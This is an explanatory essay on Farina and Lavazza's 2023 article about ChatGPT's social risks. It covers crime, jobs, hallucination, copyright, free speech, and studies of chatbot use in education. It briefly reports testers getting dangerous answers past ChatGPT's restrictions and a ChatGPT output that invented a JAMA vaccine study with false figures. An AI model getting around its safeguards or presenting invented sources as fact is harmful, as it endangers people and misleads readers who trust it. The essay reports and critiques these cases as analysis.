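# Farina and Lavazza's "ChatGPT in society: emerging issues" (2023)

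## What is the paper, and how much has it been cited?

Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza's *ChatGPT in society* is a short article on the risks of using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT across a whole society. *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* published it in June 2023, a little over six months after ChatGPT's release. Farina and Lavazza describe what could go wrong in eight areas of public life, from crime to free speech, and, in some of them, what companies, governments or users might do about it.

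Farina is a philosopher who was then at the Faculty of Humanities and Social Science of Innopolis University in Russia. Lavazza, the corresponding author, is a philosopher affiliated with the University of Pavia and the Centro Universitario Internazionale in Arezzo, both in Italy. They had already written together on experts in democracy and on approaching AI through virtue ethics, which starts from good character and human flourishing.

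### ChatGPT as the authors knew it

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. That version ran on GPT-3.5, a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Baldassarre, Fernández Nieto and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Impact of Generative AI*, give the formal definition: a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words. For any sequence of m words, the model yields a probability, which breaks down into a chain of smaller predictions:

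P(w₁, w₂, …, wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₘ | w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. To write, the program treats the user's prompt as the text so far, uses these probabilities to pick a likely next word, adds it and repeats.

The probabilities come from training. The program predicts the next word of a text, compares its prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts its internal values, called parameters, to make that word more likely. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text supplies the right answers. The best earlier language software needed text labelled by hand, which, as Baldassarre and colleagues explain, took too much time and money to make extremely large models feasible. "Large" refers to the number of parameters, which reached hundreds of billions in the leading models of 2022. ChatGPT's original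 training text was about 570 gigabytes, according to Hellström (2024), in *AI and its consequences for the written word*, and its knowledge ended in September 2021.

OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training that adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, because learning to predict the next word does not by itself make a model good at conversation. The review *ChatGPT: perspectives from human–computer interaction and psychology* describes the stages. After the initial training, human evaluators rank the model's answers by preference. A second model learns from those rankings to tell good answers from bad ones, and OpenAI uses this feedback to steer the chatbot towards the kind of answer that evaluators preferred. Evaluators also mark harmful or incorrect text, which teaches the chatbot to avoid some of it.

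Farina and Lavazza found ChatGPT's results "extraordinary in many ways", listing emails, CVs, computer code, film scripts and passes in medical licensing exams. They concluded from Microsoft's announced investment of about $10 billion that LLMs would soon be part of ordinary office software. The article therefore focuses on risks that mostly depend on very many people using the same kind of tool at once.

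### From submission to print

The journal received the manuscript on 23 December 2022, 23 days after ChatGPT's release, accepted it on 30 May 2023 and published it on 15 June. Farina and Lavazza clearly revised the text after submitting it, since they cite work from 2023 and mention in a footnote that OpenAI launched GPT-4, the next model, in March. Their argument is still about GPT-3.5.

The journal labels the piece a Perspective, a short article that uses existing literature to argue for a view and reports no new data. Farina and Lavazza draw on about fifty works, mostly scholarly, and take several of their most concrete examples from newspapers and technology news sites. They call their work "preliminary and certainly partial" and "one of the first exploratory attempts in the literature".

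Farina and Lavazza submitted their paper when almost nothing had been published on ChatGPT, but many other papers had appeared by the time it came out. Watters and Lemanski (2023), in *Universal skepticism of ChatGPT*, searched Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, and found 156 papers on ChatGPT by 8 April 2023, only two of them from 2022. The breadth of Farina and Lavazza's paper was less common than its topic. Of the 156 papers, 64 were in medicine and 56 in the social sciences, with some counted in both, and two were in the arts and humanities.

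The early literature was generally wary. Watters and Lemanski ran two sentiment analysis programs over the papers and found that negative wording dominated in every discipline. They conclude little from this, because the words that express an attitude differ between subjects. They suggest the tone was negative because papers about ethical problems can appear quickly, while studies that use the technology take longer and sometimes need an ethics committee's approval. Farina and Lavazza's article fits that pattern, although they say they write "without a preconceived pessimism" and expect many benefits.

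The article has eight headings between its introduction and its conclusion:

- Security: criminals could use ChatGPT to plan crimes, write fraudulent messages and develop malicious software.
- Politics: propagandists could produce credible disinformation in bulk and fake the appearance of a majority.
- Social biases: a model that learns from the web can spread the stereotypes it finds there.
- Culture: a chatbot carries the values of the company that built it to everyone who uses it.
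- Economy: LLMs could take over much office writing, along with work in journalism, telephone services and programming.
- Creativity and copyright: a model can imitate a particular author closely enough to raise questions of intellectual property.
- Education: students can hand in essays they did not write, and teachers lose their evidence of what the students have learned.
- Freedom of speech: someone may soon go to court to defend an LLM's right to speak, even though the authors hold that LLMs have no moral status.

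"ChatGPT in society: emerging issues" does not include the homogenisation of language, meaning the loss of variety between people's ways of writing and speaking, among its issues. The closest it comes is the worry, listed under culture, that heavy use of a single LLM would spread its makers' outlook, which is a point about ideology.

### Security and independent scrutiny

On crime, Farina and Lavazza first say that a chatbot brings together information and plans that many would-be "fraudsters, stalkers, spies, criminals, and terrorists" could not otherwise get. OpenAI had built in restrictions. Someone who asked ChatGPT about suicide, for example, got a reply discouraging it and advising them to seek specialist help. But Farina and Lavazza cite an Italian and a British newspaper, which both reported that testers had still obtained dangerous answers.

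They also worry about fraud and malware. ChatGPT can write any number of believable phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Sergey Shykevich, a threat intelligence manager at the security company Check Point, said his short-term concern was low-skilled criminals using the chatbot to develop malware. They add in a footnote that other researchers had shown how ChatGPT could help fight cybercrime.

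The newspaper reports indicate only that the restrictions of December 2022 could fail. They don't show how much a criminal gained, because that depends on what the same person could have found with a search engine or a manual, and Farina and Lavazza don't make that comparison. Shykevich's remark comes closest to addressing this. The chatbot lets an experienced programmer who turns to crime work faster, but if its code works, it may also create new offenders by enabling people who cannot program at all.

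Farina and Lavazza think it "somehow natural" that a system trained on internet text should show such flaws in its trial period. They want international, independent bodies, as well as the companies that make and sell the models, to look for flaws. These bodies should guarantee security "objectively and impartially". Farina and Lavazza make this proposal in a single sentence and do not say who would pay for the bodies, whether companies would have to give them access, or whether they could hold back a model that failed.

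Britain founded a body with part of this job in November 2023, five months after the article appeared. The AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. This gives the public a source of judgement outside the companies, but the institute belongs to one national government, and Farina and Lavazza asked for something international.

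### Jobs

The article's most pessimistic argument is the economic one. Farina and Lavazza think LLMs will differ from earlier new technologies, which they agree destroy some occupations and create others, with gains that often make up for the losses.

LLMs could write most of the routine text that companies produce, such as reports, prospectuses, internal circulars and annexes to financial documents. This would make some "if not most" administrative staff redundant. News organisations were already automating stories about sports results and share prices, where the form hardly varies, and newsrooms could shrink further. ChatGPT could also run whole telephone services if connected to a speech synthesizer. But people would find work building and maintaining LLMs.

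Farina and Lavazza argue that displaced workers can't count on moving to more interesting tasks, because neither technical nor creative jobs are safe. AI tools may replace programmers, and LLMs "are also invading the field of creativity". They conclude that the balance looks "strongly negative".

The argument's strength comes from that last step. Earlier machines took over only some kinds of work, and people moved to the rest. A technology that enters clerical, technical and creative work at the same time could break that pattern. But the argument has two weak points.

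One is the step from tasks to jobs. An administrator who spends part of the week on circulars also does other work, so an employer who automates the circulars may keep the administrator. Hellström gives a useful parallel from medicine, where observers expected radiologists to lose their skills when hospitals brought in AI systems to analyse X-ray images. More recent analyses instead emphasise a change in the work, from basic reading of images to validating and monitoring the software's output. Hellström thinks something similar is possible for writing, since generated text sometimes gets facts wrong and a person has to check them. But Hellström also thinks the need for checking will probably shrink as the tools improve, and that the financial incentives to use them are already huge.

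The claim about creative work is also weak, because it is hard to reconcile with what Farina and Lavazza write elsewhere in the article. In discussing freedom of speech, they say that LLMs appear unable to produce fully original content on their own, but are likely to achieve some creativity when a human guides them with questions and prompts. If so, creative work still needs people, though it might need fewer of them or pay them less, and either would be bad for a clerk who has been made redundant. Farina and Lavazza don't estimate how many creative jobs would remain, and the conclusion about the overall balance depends on that number.

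The sources behind the forecast are also thin. Farina and Lavazza cite a 2018 paper on automation and basic income, published four years before ChatGPT, for the negative balance, and a 2022 *Nature* news article whose headline is a question for the threat to programmers. They could hardly have done better at the time. Watters and Lemanski found that many scholars were worried about employment, but only three of the 156 papers they reviewed fell under economics, econometrics and finance.

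Farina and Lavazza are therefore making a prediction that employment figures can test. If they are right, employment should fall among office staff, journalists and programmers in the same period, and the people who leave those occupations should not move into comparable or better-paid ones. A fall in programming alone would not be enough, because their argument depends on workers losing several alternative occupations at the same time. Slow adoption of LLMs by companies would not count against them, because they give no dates.

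"ChatGPT in society" proposes nothing for people who lose their jobs. In a later perspective article on generative AI in the economy and society, *Ethical considerations and policy interventions concerning the impact of generative AI tools*, Lavazza (2024) proposed two policy interventions intended to preserve social equality and ensure transparency and pluralism, and recommended virtue ethics as the framework for any further measures.

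### Data labellers

Farina and Lavazza also raise a concern about people who already work on the technology. They cite a report that OpenAI had outsourced data work for most of its products, including ChatGPT, to several African countries at around $2 an hour. The workers looked for and labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse so that the model could learn to recognise and avoid such material.

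Most critics objected to the pay. Farina and Lavazza agree but want more attention given to the work itself, since reading such content for eight hours a day is highly stressful. They ask companies to take the workers' rights, contributions and psychological well-being more seriously. Their account relies on one press report, and they describe parts of it as alleged. Still, this is the only part of the economic discussion about harm to people already doing the work. It is also relevant to the security discussion, because the restrictions that keep ChatGPT from giving abusive answers depend partly on people who first read abusive content.

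### A rival review and a later citation

In September 2023, three months after the article appeared, Baldassarre and colleagues published a review of ChatGPT's effects on society, which gave readers an alternative overview of the subject.

For their systematic review, Baldassarre and colleagues ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar and collected 1,316 items, 1,230 of them from the Google search for blog posts and news articles. Two of the authors screened the items separately, a third settled disagreements, and 71 remained. Farina and Lavazza describe no search and choose works that serve their argument, as is normal in a Perspective. The systematic review is therefore a better source on what people were writing about ChatGPT in early 2023.

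Hellström cites Farina and Lavazza twice in an essay published in the same journal in January 2024. The essay is about human writing, and Hellström refers readers to their article and one other work for other social consequences of LLMs. Hellström also recommends the article for a more comprehensive overview of what ChatGPT can do, although its list of ChatGPT's abilities is little more than a paragraph long. Hellström doesn't discuss any of their arguments in either citation. Two passing references in one essay are not enough to judge the article's influence.

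## Can ChatGPT's text be trusted, and who is its author?

Many of the harms Farina and Lavazza describe depend on people believing what ChatGPT writes. They argue that an LLM cannot reliably check whether its output is true, yet can imitate the language and reasoning of many kinds of source. Readers may therefore mistake a false text for the work of a serious newspaper or a credible expert. Farina and Lavazza also cite earlier studies in which readers often found machine-written text more credible than text by people.

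The check is missing because training leads the program to produce likely words, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. Researchers call the result a hallucination, meaning a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact. Scholarly references are especially prone to this because their form is regular. A model can put together a plausible author, journal and year for an article that doesn't exist.

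### The vaccine study and the chess game

Farina and Lavazza take their main example from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of LLMs. Marcus reported that Shawn Oakley had asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation. ChatGPT wrote that a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had found the COVID-19 vaccine effective in only about 2 out of 100 people. It had made up both the study and the figures.

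The example shows that ChatGPT could write convincing propaganda on request. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT misleads people who ask honest questions, because Oakley asked for disinformation. A model with perfect knowledge of vaccine research could have written the same paragraph. A check on truth would have prevented this only if OpenAI had also made the model refuse such requests.

The other example fits the argument better because nobody asked ChatGPT for a falsehood. One of the two authors asked it for Garry Kasparov's best chess game, and the answer left out important material from the web and included things that did not exist. But this is only one question, and they mention it in a parenthesis without printing the answer. Chess players can also reasonably disagree about which game was best. Neither example shows how often ChatGPT was wrong.

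### The expertise effect

Farina and Lavazza describe a related problem, the "expertise effect", in which readers take oversimplified text as proper science because it sounds competent. A summary of a disputed theory, for example, can be accurate in every sentence and still give the impression that scientists have settled the matter.

Farina and Lavazza propose that science communicators should emphasise that theories are complex and always open to revision. They also warn against relying on LLMs to search for facts without human mediation or expertise.

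Teaching readers that all scientific findings are provisional addresses the false air of certainty, but it would do little against an invented study. They still couldn't tell whether a *JAMA* article exists, and people who spread disinformation about vaccines also like to say that the science is unsettled. Human expertise would help more, but the readers who most need that check are the least able to make it, since people often turn to a chatbot because they have no expert to ask.

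Farina and Lavazza also point out that ChatGPT works in several languages, so it could help researchers who don't write English well meet journals' language requirements and thereby "democratize the dissemination of knowledge". This is a real benefit, and it depends on the same fluency that causes the expertise effect. A researcher who supplies the findings and uses ChatGPT only for the English is fairly safe, because they know what the text ought to say.

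### False majorities

Farina and Lavazza worry that someone could use an LLM to post masses of similar political comments and create the appearance of a majority that does not exist. Even a model that never hallucinated could be used this way, because each comment might be an ordinary opinion, and readers would be misled about how many people hold it. Farina and Lavazza add that false and biased text could pile up on the web and become training data for later models.

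Farina and Lavazza call for better communication, marked by "truth, honesty, and moderation", and for software that detects and curbs attempts to manipulate opinion. Detection looks hard, since they also say that people can barely distinguish LLM text from human text, but software can use clues other than the text itself. They cite Monti and colleagues (2019), whose system identifies false news largely from how it spreads through a social network. The same approach might catch a thousand accounts that post in coordination, however well written their comments are. It would be less useful against an operator who takes the time to make the accounts behave differently from one another.

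### Error rates, web search and machine-checked proof

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a much better measure of reliability in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They judged about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%.

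The 45% includes answers that were true but badly sourced or short of context, so it is not a hallucination rate. News is also a hard test, since the right answer can change overnight. The companies have since replaced the models of mid-2025 with better ones. Still, the study examined thousands of answers from ordinary consumer products, and it supports Farina and Lavazza's warning far better than the Kasparov search does.

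These assistants could search the web, which the first ChatGPT could not. A program with search finds relevant pages, adds their text to the user's prompt and writes an answer from them, usually with links. The model then depends less on what it learned in training, and readers can follow a reference to check whether the study exists. But the model can still misread a page or attach a link that doesn't support the sentence. The broadcasters' figure for sourcing suggests that such errors were common in 2025.

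False output about real people has also reached the courts. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses a libel suit that the activist Robby Starbuck brought against Google over statements from its AI tools. The suit concerns allegations about particular statements and doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Mathematics has come closest to supplying the check that Farina and Lavazza found missing. Lean is a programming language for proofs. An author writes every step in a formal notation, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. Lean therefore rejects an LLM's mistakes, however many it makes and however fluently it writes.

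Someone must still check that the formal theorem is the one the printed paper describes. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a major result with a Lean proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared the Lean proof with the printed one. That comparison is a much smaller job than checking the whole proof by hand. No similar program exists for claims about vaccines or chess history, whose truth depends on evidence about the world.

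### The Dennett experiment

If readers can mistake an LLM's text for an expert's, they may also mistake it for the work of a particular person. As evidence, Farina and Lavazza cite an experiment by Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), reported in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. The researchers further trained GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who cooperated in the project. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones.

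The researchers then showed 425 participants the five answers and asked which was Dennett's. Someone who guessed would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, and the 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. The 98 ordinary participants were close to chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own.

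Schwitzgebel and colleagues called the experts' performance "substantially short of our expectations", having predicted 80%. One way to read the 51% is to suppose that an expert either recognises Dennett's answer or guesses among all five. If k is the share of answers that the expert recognises, then

k + 0.2 × (1 − k) = 0.51

which makes k about 0.39. On this simple model, people who knew Dennett's work well could recognise Dennett in roughly four cases out of ten. They had some ability to tell the difference, so the imitation was good but not perfect.

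The experiment measured resemblance to Dennett, which is different from philosophical quality and almost the opposite of originality. Dennett had published on these subjects for decades, and a participant trying to identify his answer would favour one that sounded like those publications. A machine answer with a new idea in it might have been easier to reject. The researchers also checked the answers for copied text and found little overlap, so the model was not just repeating Dennett's sentences, though it could still have been restating his ideas.

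Farina and Lavazza say that philosophy in the style of Dennett is not technically plagiarism, but might be a cultural and legal problem. The legal problem is harder to establish than they suggest. Copyright generally protects a work's words, not its style or ideas, so a convincing imitation with no copied passages is hard to challenge legally. An author might have a better case against the copying of books to train the model. The experiment isn't evidence on that question, because Dennett had agreed to take part.

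### The Copilot lawsuit

Farina and Lavazza's other copyright example misidentifies who made the accusation. They mention a class action in California over GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes computer code as a programmer types, and write that "the company" has accused GitHub of infringing copyright by failing to give attribution when Copilot reproduces open-source code. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, the plaintiffs are software developers who kept their code on GitHub, and the defendants are GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI.

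The developers' main remaining argument on appeal concerns the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law. In certain circumstances, Section 1202(b) forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or the terms of a licence. The developers say that Copilot and the related model Codex produced their code without this information.

Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim in June 2024. He held that the section applies only to identical copies and noted that the developers had not identified a "single example" of one, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. That September, he allowed an immediate appeal on the point. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 11 February 2026. Miller and Robertson (2026), in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*,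 described the judges as sceptical of the developers. The court had not issued its opinion by late May 2026, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a case page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

The requirement of an identical copy matters because LLMs rarely need to copy exactly. If the Ninth Circuit keeps it, a model could reproduce a programmer's work with small changes and no credit, and this section of the law would offer no remedy. Even if the court rejects the requirement, the developers will still have to prove that the companies removed the information unlawfully. Neither ruling would settle whether a machine may imitate Dennett's writing.

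### Can an LLM be original?

Farina and Lavazza doubt that LLMs can be authors in a full sense. They compare them to "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. In a passage that Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* quotes, Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms "without any reference to meaning". Farina and Lavazza's argument is very short, and needs two unstated steps (2 and 3 below) to work:

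1. An LLM works on statistical associations between words, and not on meanings.
2. A system that works in this way can only reproduce or recombine what people have already written.
3. Recombination alone is not full originality.
4. An LLM therefore cannot be fully original without a person's guidance.

The third step is hard to reconcile with the definition of creativity they give elsewhere in the article. Following the philosopher Margaret Boden, they define it as the ability to find new connections between ideas, alternative uses of things or unexplored possibilities. Much recombination would meet that definition, so "fully original" must mean something more demanding, but they don't say what.

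The result that Anthropic published in October 2026 is a good test because people had tried and failed to find it. The problem, 3-SAT, is to find out whether the n variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that all the formula's conditions are satisfied. Each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every choice of values takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work.

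Better methods existed, but researchers widely believed that the time must still grow exponentially. This belief is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains for general readers in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. It states that, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every case of 3-SAT in fewer than about $2^{\delta n}$ steps. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proves this false. Here o(n) is a quantity that becomes vanishingly small compared with n as n grows, so for every δ > 0 the new algorithm eventually takes fewer steps than $2^{\delta n}$. It also counts the solutions, which is harder.

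An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input" (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model writes). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Human guidance of the kind Farina and Lavazza had in mind can't explain the algorithm. Someone may have given the model the problem, but the hypothesis was 27 years old, and no one could tell from its name how to refute it.

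An earlier case falls between this and Farina and Lavazza's picture of a person steering the machine. In August 2026 Anthropic described how an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner was involved throughout, mostly by sending encouragement such as "keep going", but Claude made the mathematical choices.

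Farina and Lavazza could reply that the 3-SAT algorithm is still recombination, because the paper has 92 references and the proof builds on mathematics that people developed. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and nobody denies that they are original when they prove something new. Step 3 is false if "recombination" is broad enough to cover the refutation of a 27-year-old hypothesis, and step 2 is false if it is narrower, so the conclusion fails either way, at least for mathematics.

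This doesn't show that Claude understands mathematics in the way a person does. Originality here is a property of the output, which experts can check by comparing an algorithm with the literature, whereas understanding depends on what goes on in the system that produced it. Someone can accept the result and still hold that LLMs have no grasp of meaning, but can no longer infer from this that LLMs will produce nothing new. Whether LLMs can be original in fiction or philosophy is a more open question, because no program can verify a new idea there and critics disagree about what counts as one.

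### Free speech without a speaker

Farina and Lavazza assert, without arguing for it, that LLMs are not sentient or conscious, have no semantic capacity or intentionality (their words can't be about anything for them), and so lack moral status. An entity with moral status matters for its own sake and can be wronged. Farina and Lavazza still think free speech might cover what an LLM writes, because there are two different reasons for protecting speech.

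One reason to protect free speech is that people are entitled to make their thoughts public, as an expression of their freedom. An LLM has no such right if it has no thoughts of its own. The other reason is that speech benefits the public. Knowledge is spread throughout society, so any contribution may help others learn and decide. This reason could apply to LLMs, because a useful explanation of tax law helps its reader whether or not its source is conscious.

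Farina and Lavazza's phrase "an LLM's right to free speech" is a little misleading, because on the second reason the right belongs to the people who read the text. That reason also depends on the text being reliable, since invented studies add nothing to public knowledge. Unreliable text need not defeat the reason, though, because the law often protects people's false statements, partly from fear of letting governments decide what is true.

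American judges soon faced the kind of case Farina and Lavazza had predicted. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims. It quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

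On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and said the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by an LLM should count as speech. But she found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to a press report on Middle Tennessee State University's website.

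That is close to Farina and Lavazza's distinction, since the readers' interest survives even though the chatbot has no right of its own. Conway's order also reveals a step that they leave out. A right to receive speech helps the company only if the output is speech, and being useful to readers may not make it speech. In *Columbia Journalism Review*, Anika Collier Navaroli uses Bender and colleagues' description of language models to argue that LLM output is not speech because it has no communicative intent behind it.

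Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view, arguing that AI output is speech and that treating it as speech has better consequences than letting the government decide what an AI may say. Like Farina and Lavazza's second reason, his argument does not require a conscious speaker.

Garcia's case ended in a settlement in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed Conway's order. A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the question again. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended, and the widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

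Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that a California judge refused in August 2026 to block a state law on addictive feeds for minors, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not protected speech. That description fits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot writes new sentences, while a feed arranges other people's posts.

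## Does ChatGPT weaken students' writing and thinking?

Teachers cannot observe learning directly, so they set essays and infer from them what a student knows. Farina and Lavazza argue that ChatGPT breaks this inference:

1. Teachers need evidence that students have learned the material, because this learning is the basis of creativity and innovation.
2. An essay provides that evidence as long as students who have learned little cannot produce a good one.
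3. ChatGPT can write essays that would pass at high school or undergraduate level. Plagiarism checkers miss them because they look for copied passages, and ChatGPT composes new sentences.
4. A good essay is therefore no longer evidence of learning.

Farina and Lavazza don't state step 2. It was never quite true, since students could already pay someone to write for them, but ChatGPT does so instantly and for free.

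Optimists reply that giving up the essay would let teachers concentrate on critical thinking and on connecting ideas. Farina and Lavazza answer that teachers would still need evidence of learning. They would, but a supervised exam or a conversation could provide it, so this answer gives little reason to keep the essay. A better reason is that working out an argument in an essay gives students practice in the critical thinking that the optimists want to teach.

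The article's sentence on damage to thinking skills quotes Koplin and Hatherley, who wrote in a December 2022 guest post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that ChatGPT could "undermine the quality of education and critical thinking skills". Farina and Lavazza quote them with approval but offer no data on skill loss.

The worry combines three claims that need different evidence: cheating hides what students know, students learn less, and people lose skills they already had.

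### Hidden cheating

A student who understands the material may still submit a chatbot's essay to save time. The teacher then can't use the essay to judge what the student knows, even though the student has lost no knowledge.

Jocelyn Leitzinger, who teaches business and society at the University of Illinois in Chicago, estimated that about half of her 180 students had used ChatGPT inappropriately in one semester (AFP, *'Writing is thinking'*, 2025). *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study with better evidence, which examined how 70 undergraduates did their coursework. In a philosophy course, 20% relied heavily on chatbots for all their written assignments. More than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied it, so surveys that ask students about cheating probably miss much of it.

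### Do students learn less?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how chatbots affect learning, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2025). Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some had no AI, some had a chatbot like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a tutoring version that gave hints without giving away the answer. Both chatbots used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and has since replaced.

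The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the ordinary one scored 17% worse than students who had never had AI. KQED reported that the tutored students did about as well as those without AI. The tutoring design therefore prevented most of the harm, but the higher practice grades led to no measurable extra learning on the test. The experiment covered a few lessons in one subject, so it can't show what happens over years or in essay writing.

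*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied essay writing. The researchers divided 54 adults into three equal groups, who wrote 20-minute essays with ChatGPT (using GPT-4o, a model from May 2024), with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. When asked to quote from their finished essays, over 80% of the ChatGPT users could not, compared with around 10% of the other participants, according to AFP. The ChatGPT users' recordings also showed fewer connections between brain areas.

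People naturally struggle to quote sentences they did not write, so the quotation result doesn't establish that they learned less about the topic. The claim of a lasting effect is weaker still, because it depends on a fourth session in which only 18 people took part and switched conditions. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, calculate that its design needed about 159 participants. They also object that:

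- the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without explaining clearly how they guarded against chance findings;
- the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session;
- the search engine group quoted as well as the group without help, although it also relied on a tool.

Kosmyna told AFP that it was too early to draw conclusions from such a small sample, and rejected headlines saying that ChatGPT makes people lazier or more stupid.

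In a far larger study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary students in a county in central China through up to 30 months of ordinary schooling. They compared how students' marks changed after they started using AI with how marks changed over the same months among students who never used it. The students mostly used Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, in successive versions up to mid-2025.

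After about six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The drop in scores on entrance exams, which cover several years of material, took about two years to reach its full size of 18% for college and 24% for high school.

These effects are very large for education research. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between students), while a review of 747 education trials found a median effect of 0.10. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging marks across subjects narrows the spread, which inflates the figure, and that the effect is about half as large on the more usual measure. Students also chose whether to use AI and reported their own starting dates. A student who lost interest in school might start using AI and stop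 studying at the same time, so AI may not have caused the whole fall. The researchers reply that a fall of over 20% within six months was extremely rare among students who did not use AI.

The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who finished homework so quickly that the chatbot had probably done it for them. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got exam scores similar to theirs.

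Rismanchian and colleagues found a compatible pattern in US records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require drawing on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. By the same comparison, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% in unsupervised placement tests but fell by 25% in supervised ones. A 25% fall in odds would take a student who used to get 80% right (odds of 4 to 1) down to 75% (3 to 1).

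The contrast supports both the claim about hidden cheating and the claim about learning. The researchers could not see which students used AI or which models they used. The estimate for supervised tests is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which makes ALEKS, though the result does not make the product look good.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. In spring 2025, they gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. They let about half use AI and provided GPT-4o, then about a year old. On a test without AI straight afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later, the gain was 3.9 points, which could plausibly be due to chance, and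 the group's unaided essays were also somewhat better.

Most users in the experiment asked ChatGPT to explain things. The 9% who used it only to do the work for them handed in much better essays at first, but had no advantage a week later. That group had about six people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The results are easier to reconcile when we consider how students use their time. Contractor and Reyes fixed the time available, and both groups used nearly all of it, so students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. At home, a student can use AI to finish early and do something else. The Chinese and ALEKS data suggest that many do, and Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

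Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests. Many of those experiments used specially designed tutors, so the average doesn't measure the effect of ordinary ChatGPT use. An earlier, more favourable summary of 51 studies no longer counts as evidence because Springer Nature retracted it over discrepancies in the analysis, as Futurism's *Lesson Unlearned* reports.

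The models in all these studies are old by late-2026 standards. A 2026 review, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between studies using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the stronger model. Today's models could explain material better, but they can also complete much longer assignments, which makes delegating more tempting.

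### Losing skills people already had

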